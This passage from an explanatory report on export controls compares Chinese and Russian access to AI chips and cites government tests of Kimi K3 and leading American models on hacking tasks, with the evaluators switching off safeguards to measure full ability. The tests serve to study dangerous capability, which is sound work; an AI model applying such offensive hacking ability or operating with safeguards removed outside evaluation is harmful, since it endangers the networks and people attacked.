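If these shortcuts fully made up for the shortage, the best Chinese models would be as good as the best American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, summarise a test from July 2026 in which British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading American models on hacking tasks:

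| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Running their own code through 41 software flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10, for the strongest |

K3 was clearly behind the American models, but perhaps not by long. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a British report from March, in which the best public models completed just over half of a simulated attack on a company and none finished it. If the two simulations were similarly difficult, K3 was about four months behind. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Both tests cover only hacking, so the gap on other tasks could be larger or smaller.

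Chinese developers would be about two years behind, rather than months, if domestic chip supply determined the quality of their models. Nvidia supplies about 21 times as much computing power as all Chinese designers together, and at the growth rate that Pilz and colleagues found, training runs take about two years to grow by that factor.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers have had access to Nvidia chips, at home and abroad, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in production. They can learn from published research and from the answers of stronger models. They can also concentrate their chips on a few important training runs, leaving fewer for users and experiments. Moonshot's success with K3 is therefore not evidence that Chinese chips are sufficient, since K3's test results don't depend on which chips were used to train it.

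Both sides are partly right. As Gupta and colleagues expected, controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from building models that come within months of the best. But the shortage seems to limit how many people can use those models and how many ideas developers can try. The November rule will be a harder test, because it restricts one of the main ways developers have avoided relying on Chinese chips. Its effect on new models may take a year or more to appear, since developers can keep using the chips they already have.

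### Russia, a sanctioned country without an advanced foundry

Russia is under similar sanctions but has no equivalent of SMIC. Its largest chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips in volume at 90 nm and above. That is seven generations behind 7 nm (65, 45, 32, 22, 14, 10 and 7), and if density had doubled each time, Mikron's chips would have less than a hundredth as many transistors per square millimetre as 7 nm chips. Multi-patterning can't close that gap. Russian companies designed more modern processors, such as the Baikal and Elbrus lines, but TSMC manufactured them, and it stopped after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

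Russia therefore has to import its AI accelerators. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia within five months. If each server held eight accelerators, that would be about 8,900 chips. That many would be useful to a bank or a search company, but it is only slightly more than one of Huawei's largest systems holds. Renting accelerators is also becoming harder, because the American rule of November 2026 covers Russian customers as well as Chinese ones.

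Russia could turn to Chinese accelerators, but Huawei can't meet demand at home and has little reason to give Russia priority. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind leading AI systems at about 90%, which leaves Russia competing with every other country for the rest. Russia can only respond to tighter controls by looking for another seller, whereas China can produce more of its own chips, even if they are worse and more expensive.
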